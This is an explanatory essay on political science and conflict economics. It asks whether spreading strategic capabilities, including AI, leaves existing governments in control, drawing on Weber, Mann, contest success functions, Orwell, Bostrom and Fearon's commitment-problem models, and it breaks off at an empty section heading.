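# Does wider access to powerful capabilities leave existing governments in control?

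## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

When a powerful new weapon or technology becomes widely available, control over a society may pass to the people who newly acquire it or stay with the existing government. Political scientists and sociologists have approached this question mostly by studying how states form, survive and die. Wide access seems to favour the weak, who had nothing like the technology before, but the strong can adopt it too. The strong usually have more money to buy it and more people to operate it, so they may still be in control once everyone has adopted it.

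In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether freely publishing artificial intelligence (AI) code and research would tie influence over advanced AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. He thought the answer could go either way.

### The terms

A strategic capability is a weapon, technology or form of organisation strong enough to change who can coerce whom, such as a cannon that can breach a castle wall. A slightly better plough would not qualify. Access means being able to use a capability, whether or not one owns the inputs or can stop others from using it. Someone who rents computing time from a company has access until the company closes the account.

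Control is the ability to make decisions that others in a territory or domain must in practice obey. Wealth does not automatically bring control. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) observed that General Motors ruled the assembly of its cars but not the territory around Detroit. Leverage is the ability to affect another party's interests to change its behaviour, for instance by taxing, seizing, banning or attacking. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) give the example of a state that threatens to cut an AI company off from the electricity grid.

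The existing power holders are the governments that have control before a capability spreads, and the elites who act through them. A new power centre is a group outside the government that has gained a strategic capability and could use it independently. The British East India Company is an extreme example of a private body doing this. By the nineteenth century, it had its own army and collected taxes.

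Displacement means that a government loses control to another party. Revolutionaries may overthrow it, or it may stay in office while a general makes its decisions. Absorption is the opposite outcome, where the government takes over, licenses or subordinates the new power centre. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) thought that the modern state began this way everywhere, as princes took soldiers, money and offices from vassals and other private power holders who had held them in their own right.

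### Force, and what else a government needs

Weber's lecture is also the source of the best-known definition of the state. He defines it as a group of people that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. "Legitimate" here means only that people consider the force legitimate. Private guards may carry weapons, but they have the right to use them only as far as the state permits.

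The definition is too narrow to test who has control, and Weber's own lecture contains several of the corrections. He told his audience that force is neither the normal nor the only means of the state. A ruler also needs officials who obey, which takes salaries and honours as well as fear, and command of the money, buildings and equipment they work with. Mann added that modern governments tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and store and recall huge amounts of information about their populations. In capitalist democracies, the politicians who head this apparatus depend on financiers and voters. Money, information and consent can therefore each give somebody power over decisions without the use of force.

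Mann kept most of Weber's definition but dropped the part that equates the state with military force. He argued that soldiers can govern everyday behaviour only near where they are stationed. Farther away, they can only punish disobedience. His example was Britain's expedition to the Falklands, which could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have done so again, but could not give the islands a political future.

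Consent is harder to measure than military strength. In *State-Making Lessons For International Relations Research* (2019), the political scientist Douglas Lemke used 2006 scores to plot 181 states by their capacity to govern and their legitimacy, meaning how far the population accepts the state as appropriate. In most states, capacity and legitimacy rose together. Russia, Belarus, Libya and Syria had more capacity than legitimacy and relied on coercion, and by the time Lemke wrote, disaster had struck Libya and Syria. Two cases out of four are at most a hint that states relying on force without consent are fragile. The measurements are also rough, since different measures of legitimacy correlate with one another at only about 0.4 to 0.6.

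### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The idea that governments will keep control as capabilities spread contains two separate claims.

The access claim is that spreading a capability leaves the existing distribution of control in place. The reasoning is that a capability gives power only when combined with money, people, territory, organisation and legitimacy (its complementary resources), and that the existing power holders have most of these.

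Leverage claim: governments can subdue any new power centre before it displaces them.

The access claim and the leverage claim both end with the government in place, which is probably why people confuse them, but the access claim can be true when the leverage claim is false. Suppose a medieval king and a dozen great lords all learn to build stone castles at the same time, and each builds in proportion to his lands. Nobody's rank changes, so the access claim holds. But the king could not subdue his strongest lord before, and he still can't. Mann describes medieval European states as governing largely through nobles, clergy and towns that controlled the means of government themselves. In a kingdom like that, the leverage claim is false because reproducing the existing distribution of power also reproduces the king's weakness.

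Suppose cheap rifles reach every village in a country where only the army had firearms. The villages gain a great deal relative to the army, and tax collectors who used to give orders have to bargain, so the access claim fails. The leverage claim is still true if the army can still defeat any village, or any league of villages, that marches on the capital.

Taken literally, the leverage claim is false, because it covers "any" new power centre and rebel armies have sometimes won. A weaker version, about how often governments prevail and under what conditions, is worth testing. The word "before" also needs defining. Lemke and Crabtree (2019), in *Territorial Contenders*, identified 187 groups that governed populations inside the borders of 62 recognised states, with exclusive control of their territory and no general diplomatic recognition. The jihadist group ISIS is the most notorious example.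 On average these groups had access to about 9,000 troops and governed 1.5 million people. In each case the recognised government lacked control of part of its own country, sometimes for years, yet many of the groups were eventually defeated militarily by that same government. Such a case can count for or against the leverage claim, depending on whether the test looks at the province or the capital, and at the first year or the tenth, so the territory and the deadline have to be fixed in advance.

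### Control over whom?

Weber described politics as a struggle over the distribution of power "either among states or among groups within a state". His second category needs to be split in two here, because a government's position against organised private groups, such as companies and militias, can differ from its position against its own citizens. The three distributions of control are therefore between a government and private groups, among governments, and between a government and its citizens.

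A government can keep its position against other states and armed groups while gaining power over its own citizens, as an invented case shows. Northmark and Southmark are neighbours with armies of similar strength. A company starts selling cheap drones that recognise faces, and it sells them to anyone. Both armies buy them, and neither gains an advantage over the other. A smugglers' militia in Northmark's hills buys them too. The militia and the army can now see each other from farther off, and the militia remains as outmatched as before. But Northmark's police also fly the drones over the capital. People there used to be able to force a minister out by filling the main square, and they stop doing it once they learn that the police can name everyone in the crowd by evening. An observer who reported only that Northmark's government had stayed in control would be correct, but would leave out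 that its citizens had lost their main means of putting pressure on it.

Mann's terms for what Northmark's government acquired are infrastructural power and despotic power. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Despotic power is the range of actions the state elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Mann treated the two as separate dimensions and placed modern capitalist democracies high on infrastructural power and low on despotic power. But he expected more infrastructural power to make despotic power more likely over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups.

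A private group can also gain power without the government losing any. Singh and Reuel argue that governments and AI companies often strengthen each other, for example when a state subsidises a company that supplies it with surveillance tools. Their evidence is a handful of case studies from large powers, which show that this happens but give little idea of how often. Where it does happen, citizens may lose out.

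### What would count as evidence

We can test the access claim by comparing who had control before a capability spread with who had it afterwards. The claim gains support if the parties keep the same ranking even though the weaker ones used the capability, and if those with the most complementary resources benefited most. If a government stays on top because nobody else adopted the capability, that doesn't support the claim. Lasting gains by parties with few resources would count against it.

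Mann offers a possible example of such a gain in the history of writing. In Mesopotamia, writing began inside the state, where scribes at temple storehouses used it to record property and debts, and it later served the bureaucracies of the first empires. By around 1000 BC, when alphabetic script and parchment were becoming common, the pioneers were traders, village priests and loose federations of small states, among them the Phoenicians and the Greeks. From then on, their power rivalled that of the empires. This counts against the access claim, but the change took about two thousand years, and so much else changed in that time that it is hard to say how much of it writing caused. Mann also gives an example of the opposite, in which the Soviet state built its surveillance and accounting systems on techniques that capitalist enterprises had pioneered. He concluded that virtually no technique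 of power belongs by nature either to the state or to the groups outside it.

Testing the leverage claim requires different cases, where a new power centre had both the means and the will to act independently. A country where no challenge occurred proves little, since potential challengers may have feared the government or may not have existed. A case supports the claim if the government subdued or absorbed a real challenger in time. Absorption counts only if the government gives the orders afterwards, so a case where a militia joins the army and then picks the defence minister does not qualify. A case counts against the claim if the challenger displaced the government outright, or if the government had ample means on paper but failed to use them until it was too late.

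It also matters whose leverage kept a government in place. Kuwait's survival, for example, is evidence of British leverage but little evidence of Kuwait's own. In October 1920 forces sent by Ibn Saud, the future king of Saudi Arabia, defeated a Kuwaiti contingent outside the city of Jahra. The Kuwaiti commander appealed to Britain, which sent warplanes, warships and marines, and the Saudi forces withdrew. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020), which recounts the episode, concludes that without repeated British intervention Kuwait and four neighbouring principalities would in all likelihood be Saudi provinces today.

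If leverage came mainly from strength, strong states should outlast weak ones. Lemke (2019) expected this, arguing that capacity and legitimacy prolong a state's life. But his later book, *How States Die* (2025), which counts unrecognised territorial groups as states, found that state strength was unrelated to state death and that victories in conflict were not associated with longer survival. This is some evidence against the leverage claim but doesn't refute it, because state death, as Lemke defined it in 2019, includes conquest by another state and voluntary union, neither of which is caused by a new power centre at home.

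### Two traps in reading history

The governments that survived are the easiest to study. Europe had more than 500 states and statelets in 1490, and the vast majority have disappeared. The sociologist Charles Tilly, criticising his own earlier work, pointed out that a history that works backwards from today's states leaves out the ones that disappeared. Such a history will mostly cover rulers who beat their challengers. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* compares this error to one from the Second World War, when analysts wanted to add armour to bombers where the returning planes had holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not returned.

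Adding missing cases can change the answer. Tilly's theory that war favoured large states rested on a few prominent examples, such as England and France. When the political scientist Scott Abramson assembled data on all European political units between 1100 and 1790, he found that smaller states were more likely to survive. The Correlates of War list, a widely used modern source, required a state to maintain diplomatic relations with Britain and France; *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* drops that rule and adds 100 states, for a total of 363. Lemke and Crabtree (2020) point out in *Territorial contenders in world politics* that researchers have also tended to leave out groups that held territory without recognition. Fazal reports in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but such disappearances have been rare since 1945. A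 study that begins in 1945 will therefore make states look much safer than one that begins in 1816.

Collecting famous upsets produces the opposite bias. Most people have heard of the conquistadors, but far fewer could name an expedition that failed. *Selection Bias in Comparative Politics* explains that cases chosen for their outcome can be used to explain only the differences among those cases. A list of successful conquests may show how they differed from one another, but not how often a small group with an advantage wins.

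The other trap is that rebels who win become "the government", so a table that records only whether a country had a government in control will show no break. Lemke avoids this by counting a revolution that replaces the core institutions of authority as the death of one state and the birth of another. He counts one Cuban state created by decolonisation in the early twentieth century and a second created by revolution in the late 1950s. The access and leverage claims can be tested with the same precaution, by naming the power holders before the capability spreads and then checking whether those people and institutions still have control afterwards. The elites behind a government need checking separately, because they may outlast it. Speaking just after the German revolution of 1918, Weber observed that its leaders had gained control of the state's staff and equipment, but said that whether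 they could also take over the capitalist enterprises was a different question.

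## When does giving everyone a capability leave the balance of power unchanged?

Economists who study conflict use a formula in which, under certain conditions, giving everyone a capability leaves the balance of power exactly as it was. Most of those conditions are easy to violate.

### The formula

A contest success function turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2007), compares these functions to the production functions that economists use to relate inputs to output. One of the most common versions is:

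p_i = (a_i R_i)^m / Σ_j (a_j R_j)^m

Here p_i is side i's chance of winning, R_i is the resources it commits, and a_i is how effective the capability makes each unit of those resources. The denominator adds up the same expression for every side. The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effective effort raises a side's chance of winning. A side with twice its opponent's effective effort has twice the chance of winning if m is 1, and four times the chance if m is 2. In the standard equations of military combat, which date to Lanchester in 1916, the larger effective force always wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that this is the limit of the formula as m goes to infinity.

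Suppose a capability spreads to everyone and makes everyone more effective by the same factor a. Then a^m multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the shares don't change. The table shows this calculation for a government with 90 units of resources and a private group with 10.

| What changes | Government / group, m = 1 | Government / group, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
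| Nothing | 90 / 10 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
| Both become five times as effective | 90 / 10 | 98.8 / 1.2 |
| Both gain 50 units | 70 / 30 | 84.5 / 15.5 |
| Only the group becomes five times as effective | 64 / 36 | 76 / 24 |
| Only the group becomes nine times as effective | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

A fivefold advantage still leaves the group likely to lose, because it started with a ninth of the government's resources. It needs a ninefold multiplier to match the government, whatever the value of m.

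Unchanged shares do not make the government safe, though. If p is a probability and ten such groups rebel one after another, a government with a 90% chance of winning each contest has only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If its chance of winning each contest is 98.8%, that rises to about 88%.

### An assumption inside the formula

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) works out which formulas for each contestant's chance of winning follow from which axioms. Its key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, under which the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on whether a third takes part. If three parties have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% and the third withdraws, the first still has twice the second's chance.

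That axiom alone does not settle whether a shared multiplier cancels out. *New contest success functions* (2014) explains that Skaperdas derived the ratio formula by adding scale invariance, the assumption that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number does not change anyone's chance of winning. An argument that uses the ratio formula to support the access claim therefore assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

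Skaperdas also derived a rival formula from translation invariance, the assumption that adding the same amount to everyone's effort changes nothing. In this version only the gap between the two sides matters. Hirshleifer wrote it for two sides with efforts C1 and C2 as:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C2 − C1)])

The parameter k plays the same role as m did before. With k at 0.02 and efforts of 90 and 10, the government's share is 83%. Doubling both sides' efforts widens the gap from 80 to 160 and raises the government's share to 96%, but giving each side 50 extra units leaves both the gap and the share unchanged. In the difference version, then, an equal addition is neutral and a shared multiplier helps the government, whereas in the ratio version the multiplier is neutral and an equal addition helps the group.

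Hirshleifer suggested the ratio version for battles under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that keep working. He thought the difference version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted, conditions that seem closer to those a government faces when it chases rebels through mountains.

The difference version also allows for peace and surrender. In the ratio version, the two sides can't both settle on making no effort, because either could then take the whole prize with the slightest effort. In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference version, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and gets 7%. Most private groups never fight their governments, which is a point in favour of the difference version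 for ordinary politics. The rest of this section uses the ratio version because it is more favourable to the access claim, which still fails in several ways.

### What breaks the result

A capability multiplies resources if its usefulness grows with what its owner already has, and adds to them if it doesn't. A better rifle multiplies resources, because an army with nine times as many soldiers can use nine times as many rifles. A weapon that works without soldiers adds to them, so if each side gets one bomb, the weaker side gains more relative to what it had. If the two sides start with 90 and 10 units, adding 50 to each moves the shares to 70/30 at m = 1. Adding 1,000 to each would move them to about 52/48, because the capability would have replaced the money and soldiers that used to separate the two sides.

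A temporary lead can have lasting effects. Suppose the group gets the fivefold multiplier a year before the government does. At m = 1, its share rises to 36% and falls back to 10% when the government catches up, unless the group has used the year to take some of the government's 90 units. If it took 30, the government would hold 60 and the group 40, and equal adoption would then preserve that split instead of the original 90/10. The government may just as well be the early adopter, since it can usually spend more, and it might use its lead to act against the group preventively.

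A capability can also change m. If it lowers m from 2 to 1, the group's share rises from 1.2% to 10%, even if the two sides' relative fighting ability stays the same. Terrain sometimes lowers m. *Fight the Power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) describes how Powell's small American force survived an attack by Crazy Horse's warriors, who outnumbered it 25 to 1. The attackers crowded up a ravine where they could not use their greater numbers, and several soldiers could shoot at each man who reached the front. A technology that let a few defenders hold a narrow place would also lower m, while one that let a large army concentrate all its fire would raise it.

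Finally, the formula treats resources as a single quantity, but a government with most of the money and soldiers may lack something else that a capability needs. Hausken (2016) distinguishes substitutable efforts, where one member of a group can do all the work, from complementary efforts, where every member has to contribute. Suppose a capability needs both money and engineers, and its power is the product of the two. A government with 90 units of money and one engineer is then only as powerful as a group with 10 units and nine engineers. In AI, the scarce input may be computing hardware. Money can often buy a missing input, so the group keeps its advantage in engineers only while they refuse to work for the government or the government can't hire them fast enough.

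### The paradox of power

The calculations so far assume that each side spends all its resources on the contest. Governments normally don't, because they also pay for hospitals and roads, while a small armed group may do little except fight.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, noted that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He explained that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. In Heley's (2022) re-implementation of the model, published under the same title, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the two sides fight over the income they jointly produce. A side that can produce little may gain more by seizing a share of that income than by adding to it. Hirshleifer also applied the paradox to citizens, using it to explain why political systems redistribute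 income from rich to poor.

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work out a simpler case, in which two equally skilled nations fight over an outside prize with m at 1. Each nation does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value on the war, however rich it is. If the government with 90 units and the group with 10 fought over a prize worth 40, each would spend 10 and have an even chance of winning. The government would have 80 units left and the group would have none. The government could improve its odds by spending more, but the gain would be worth less than the extra units spent.

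The paradox weakens when the poorer side has less than a quarter of the prize's value to spend. Under the notes' formulas, with a prize worth 160, the group spends all 10 of its units and the government spends 30, so the government wins 75% of the time. With a prize worth 1,000, the government spends all 90 of its units and the original 90/10 split returns. Hirshleifer found another exception: the richer side gains relative to the poorer one when conflict is decisive enough (high m).

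The paradox therefore applies best to limited stakes, such as a border district or a subsidy. A government that believes it is fighting for survival has reason to use all its resources, which gives it the full advantage of having more of them. But it has to recognise the danger in time, and the model excludes this problem by assuming that both sides know what the prize is worth.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

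In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. In his view, the American and French revolutions were possible because people could make muskets almost anywhere. Rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for independence, sometimes with success.

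Suppose a weapon takes 50 units to acquire and, in the formula, makes a side's remaining units ten times as effective. The government acquires it and has 40 of its 90 units left, which fight as the equivalent of 400. The group has too few units to acquire it and still has 10. At m = 1, the government's share rises from 90% to nearly 98%, which is Orwell's despotic case.

His democratic case is harder to express in these terms. Abolishing the fee lets both sides use the multiplier, which only returns the shares to 90/10. For the weak to end up better off than before anybody had the weapon, it has to do something other than multiply both sides' strength equally, such as add the same amount to each side or make superior numbers less decisive. But the weak do gain if the government had the weapon first. A government that alone has a fivefold multiplier holds about 98% at m = 1, and falls back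 to 90% when the group gets the weapon too. Part of the disagreement about whether cheap weapons help the weak may come from this choice of starting point.

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it". If a government finds a counter, the weaker group loses its multiplier while the government keeps its own.

Orwell offered the rule as a generalisation with exceptions and supported it with only a few examples, such as the familiar link between gunpowder and the fall of feudalism, which is not much evidence. Because only three or four countries could build the atomic bomb, he also expected two or three super-states to divide the world and probably to agree tacitly never to use it on one another. The bomb would make these states roughly equal while taking away the power of subject peoples and classes to revolt. As the Los Angeles Times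 observed in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), he did not foresee what would happen if a super-state collapsed. The Soviet government lost power when the country broke up in 1991, despite having a huge arsenal of the world's most expensive weapon.

### When both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and of defending against attack. Some scholars have expressed it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. This implies that six dollars will overcome two, and that two armies that both double in size should fight to the same result as before. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that such predictions are often wrong, and asked how the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

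One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If a system has N flaws and the two sides search at random and independently, the attacker with effort A, facing a defender with effort D, can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

When attackers and defenders put equally more effort into finding a system's flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have found 1.6 that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 at eight, and reaches zero at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it from automated tools for finding flaws, if the tools become good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce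 new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps along a front where an attacker can mass its forces, but large enough armies can fill the whole front. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

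Defence wins in the end only if a defender who fully covers a point can hold it, and has the resources to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way long before there are enough of them for full coverage. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of them hit, two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100, so more missiles on both sides favour the attacker. Drone swarms can hover and coordinate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible, but far from certain, that they will eventually favour defence.

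These models are deliberately simple and cover only a single round of fighting, but they show how a capability can spread evenly and still change who can attack whom. While the capability is new and scarce, small attackers may find more openings than before, even though the government has it too. Later the advantage may go to defenders. A government is defending when hackers attack a ministry, but it is attacking when its police try to break into a dissident's phone or its army tries to retake a rebel province. If defence becomes very strong, governments and private groups may be safe from each other.

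### Destroying is easier than governing

Contest success functions divide a prize between the contestants, so they leave out a contestant who can ruin the prize without being able to win it. For example, a terrorist group with a tenth of a government's resources might be able to destroy a city even if it couldn't run one.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an extreme version, "easy nukes", in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. If bombs were that easy to make, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out a nuclear attack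 whatever the punishment, which would mean more than 50 attackers in a country of 50 million people.

A person with such a bomb might be able to veto a government policy by threatening a city, if the government believed the threat. But they couldn't use the bomb to collect taxes or staff a court. Mann remarked that distant soldiers can punish disobedience but not govern daily life, and this applies even more to a weapon that can only explode. Everyone else would have the bomb too, and thousands of people with incompatible demands couldn't all get their way, so having a veto wouldn't give anyone control.

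Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. Bostrom's pessimistic scenario resembles Orwell's barbarism in that law and order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars. But his optimistic scenario has a stronger police state, with informers, constant digital monitoring, frequent raids on homes and harsh penalties for owning banned materials, perhaps execution on the spot. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

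He generalises this into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless governments gain far greater powers of prevention. For weapons that any individual can use, the remedy is policing that can stop nearly every attack before it happens. As an example, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. Some dangers also call for strong global governance, because a catastrophe for everyone could start in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens.

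Spreading destructive power could therefore make a government stronger relative to its citizens but weaker relative to other states. Governments that refused to take part would be the most likely to lose control, and Bostrom notes that a dominant superpower could in theory impose the arrangement on the rest. He acknowledges that such powers could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and he does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

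Demand for stronger government doesn't guarantee that governments will become stronger. Bostrom himself points out that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy nukes and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, governments might gain surveillance powers without the danger that was supposed to justify them.

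### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't predict whether groups will form alliances. Nine groups with 10 units each have as many resources between them as the government with 90. If they fight separately at m = 2, the government's share is 90% and each group's is about 1%. If they merge, the contest is even. Skaperdas's independence axiom excludes alliances by assuming that a third party's presence doesn't affect the relative chances of the other two, which it clearly does if it is allied with one of them. Vesperoni likewise considers a similar function unsuitable when some players collude or when geography or culture keeps certain players from competing with one another. A capability that makes it easier for scattered groups to find and trust each other could hurt a government badly without changing anyone's resources.

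The formula also leaves out legitimacy. It takes a government's 90 units as given, but soldiers who think the government has no right to rule may refuse to fight for it, leaving it with fewer. In democracies, belief in the rules can replace fighting altogether. *Vote or fight* models elections and force as substitutes, where an election settles who governs only if the loser accepts the result. In that model, incumbents are more willing to fight than opposition parties. If only the incumbent is willing, the opposition concedes and a dominant-party system results. An incumbent can thus keep power without fighting because the opposition is unwilling to start a damaging fight, rather than because of a popular mandate or superior weapons.

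Both sides lose resources in a war, so they may prefer to bargain for a settlement that reflects their strength. They still arm themselves under a settlement, and Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, found that two equal sides spend more on arms to guard one than they would to fight. A new capability can then change the terms of a settlement even if nobody uses it. If the group in the example became five times as effective, it might ask for a third of the province's tax revenue, and the government might agree. Its ministers would still be in office and its army undefeated, but the government would have given up part of its control.

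## What leverage does a government have over a new power centre?

A contest success function models a fight between two sides based on the strength each has when the fight starts. But a government can often choose when to start it, and may do best to move while its rival still has only a few dozen people and a rented office. The claim that a government has leverage over a new power centre relies on this timing advantage. The argument for this claim has five steps, each with its own premise.

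1. A new power centre needs premises, people, money, supplies and customers, which are all inside some government's territory. Premise: the power centre cannot move or hide them beyond that government's reach.
2. That government can tax, license, seize, arrest or attack. Premise: its officials and soldiers carry out the order, and its courts do not stop them.
3. Acting against a small rival costs the government less than living with a large one. Premise: the government does not rely on the rival for something it cannot replace.
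4. The government notices the rival's growth while acting is still cheap. Premise: the growth is visible, and slower than the government's decisions.
5. The government therefore subdues or absorbs the rival before the rival can resist. Premise: its leaders agree about the threat and have no better bargain available.

The word "some" in step 1 matters because the government with leverage may not be the one in danger. For example, Parliament could discipline the East India Company through its directors in London, but the Indian rulers the Company fought could not.

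Besides police raids, step 2 includes the measures Singh and Reuel list for AI companies: antitrust suits, compulsory audits, export controls, limits on chip supplies and an obligation to use government-run data centres. Most of these would slow a company down without closing it, so a government has many options between doing nothing and using force.

### Why a government would act early

Suppose a government and a rival both want something, such as tax revenue, and the government holds 90 of the 100 units. Subduing the rival now would use up 10 units and leave the government with 80. If it waits, the rival will grow and the government will end up with 60. The government does better to act now, if it foresees the rival's growth.

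Attacking can make sense even if the government isn't certain the rival will grow. If the rival has a one-in-three chance of growing, attacking and waiting both leave the government with 80 units on average, so any higher probability favours attacking. But a government that followed this rule would attack many harmless groups. If ten groups each had a 40% chance of growing, it would attack all ten, though on average six of them would never have become a threat.

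The two sides don't settle, even though a permanent split of 85 to 15 would leave both better off than a fight, which destroys 10 units and so leaves the rival with 10 at most. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* attributes such failures to a problem of commitment. Once the rival is strong enough to claim 40 units, nothing makes it settle for 15, and the government knows this in advance. The government may therefore fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions and the government doesn't fear an attack.

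In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what the declining side loses by fighting, and δ is how much the declining side values the next period relative to this one. The whole prize is worth 1 per period. If the rising side's chances will grow from 10% to 40% and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.26 and the right side is 0.01c. The declining side would then fight even if c were 5, the value of the whole prize for five periods, because it would bear that loss once but would lose power permanently if it waited.

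*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found the same mechanism in models of preventive war, surprise attack, coups and civil war. Fighting breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, if a war destroys a tenth of the prize and both sides are patient, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points for fighting to break out.

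This leverage depends on the shift happening in one period. If the rival gains the same 30 points at a rate of three a year, the shift never passes the threshold, because each year the rival can offer the government enough to make fighting unattractive. The government may then give way little by little until it is down to 60, without ever having had a good moment to fight. Powell describes a related model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. As long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, they never fight, and one side keeps conceding. A concession that changes the odds abruptly, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war, although Powell argues that the jump would usually have to be fairly large. Governments are therefore most likely to act against rivals that grow in large, visible jumps.

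Powell also gives a reason to attack a rival that isn't growing. Guarding against it forever may cost more than trying to eliminate it. If guarding against a militia costs one unit a year, spending 10 units to destroy it pays off after ten years.

These models were written mainly about states, which have no court above them to enforce a promise. A company inside a country can accept licence conditions that a judge will enforce, which is one reason governments regulate most large companies instead of crushing them. But this works only while the government can still enforce the judge's rulings against the company. A rival can also make attacking it less tempting by limiting its own strength, as Fearon points out. For this reason, states that gained territory in the old European balance of power sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains.

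The weaker side may also strike first. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler who occasionally gets a chance to grab more power, up to a limit that depends on factors such as military technology and geography. The opposition therefore has a reason to fight before the ruler becomes too strong. The two can share power only if the limit is neither very high nor very low, and even then mutual suspicion may cause a conflict that both wanted to avoid. A technology that greatly raised the limit, by giving a ruler far more power over opponents, could therefore provoke an early revolt. *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012), which models state-building, likewise finds that factions fight when power is shifting rapidly, partly to prevent shifts against them.

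### Buying a rival off or fighting it

Governments in weak states often face an opposition that is already armed, so they have missed the chance to act early. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell, 2013) models what happens next as a game with no fixed end between a government and an armed opposition. In each period the government decides how much to offer the opposition and how fast to try to consolidate its power. The opposition can accept the offer and let the consolidation go ahead, or fight to disrupt it.

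Powell finds that a government always tries to gain a monopoly of violence if it has "coercive power", roughly the ability to weaken the opposition by making fighting less worthwhile for it. Whether it does so peacefully depends on the "contingent spoils", the extra economic benefits that come once a monopoly of violence has made the country more secure. If these are small, the government buys the opposition off and eliminates it as fast as it can without a war. If they are large, it tries to defeat the opposition militarily.

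A more prosperous peace makes war more likely, plausibly because buying a rival off takes time, and the delay forfeits more income when there is more to gain. For example, nobody may be willing to develop an oilfield until the local militia has gone. If the field would earn one unit a year, a ten-year buyout gives up 10 units of income, which may be less than a war would cost. If it would earn 10 units a year, the buyout gives up 100, and a short war becomes more attractive. If this explanation is right, a government would be less patient with a group that stood in the way of a very profitable technology.

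Payments can keep a rival quiet without giving it any power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, distinguish between sharing spoils and sharing power, and count a deal as power sharing only if it also makes breaking the deal harmful to the ruler. Saudi citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of political organisation, but they cannot enforce this bargain, so the ruler has given up money and kept control. A militia that keeps its weapons after a peace deal can punish the ruler for breaking a promise, which makes the ruler's promises believable, but it can also use those weapons to overthrow the ruler. A deal like the Saudi one can count as absorption, while one like the militia's leaves the new power centre in place.

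### How governments have taken control

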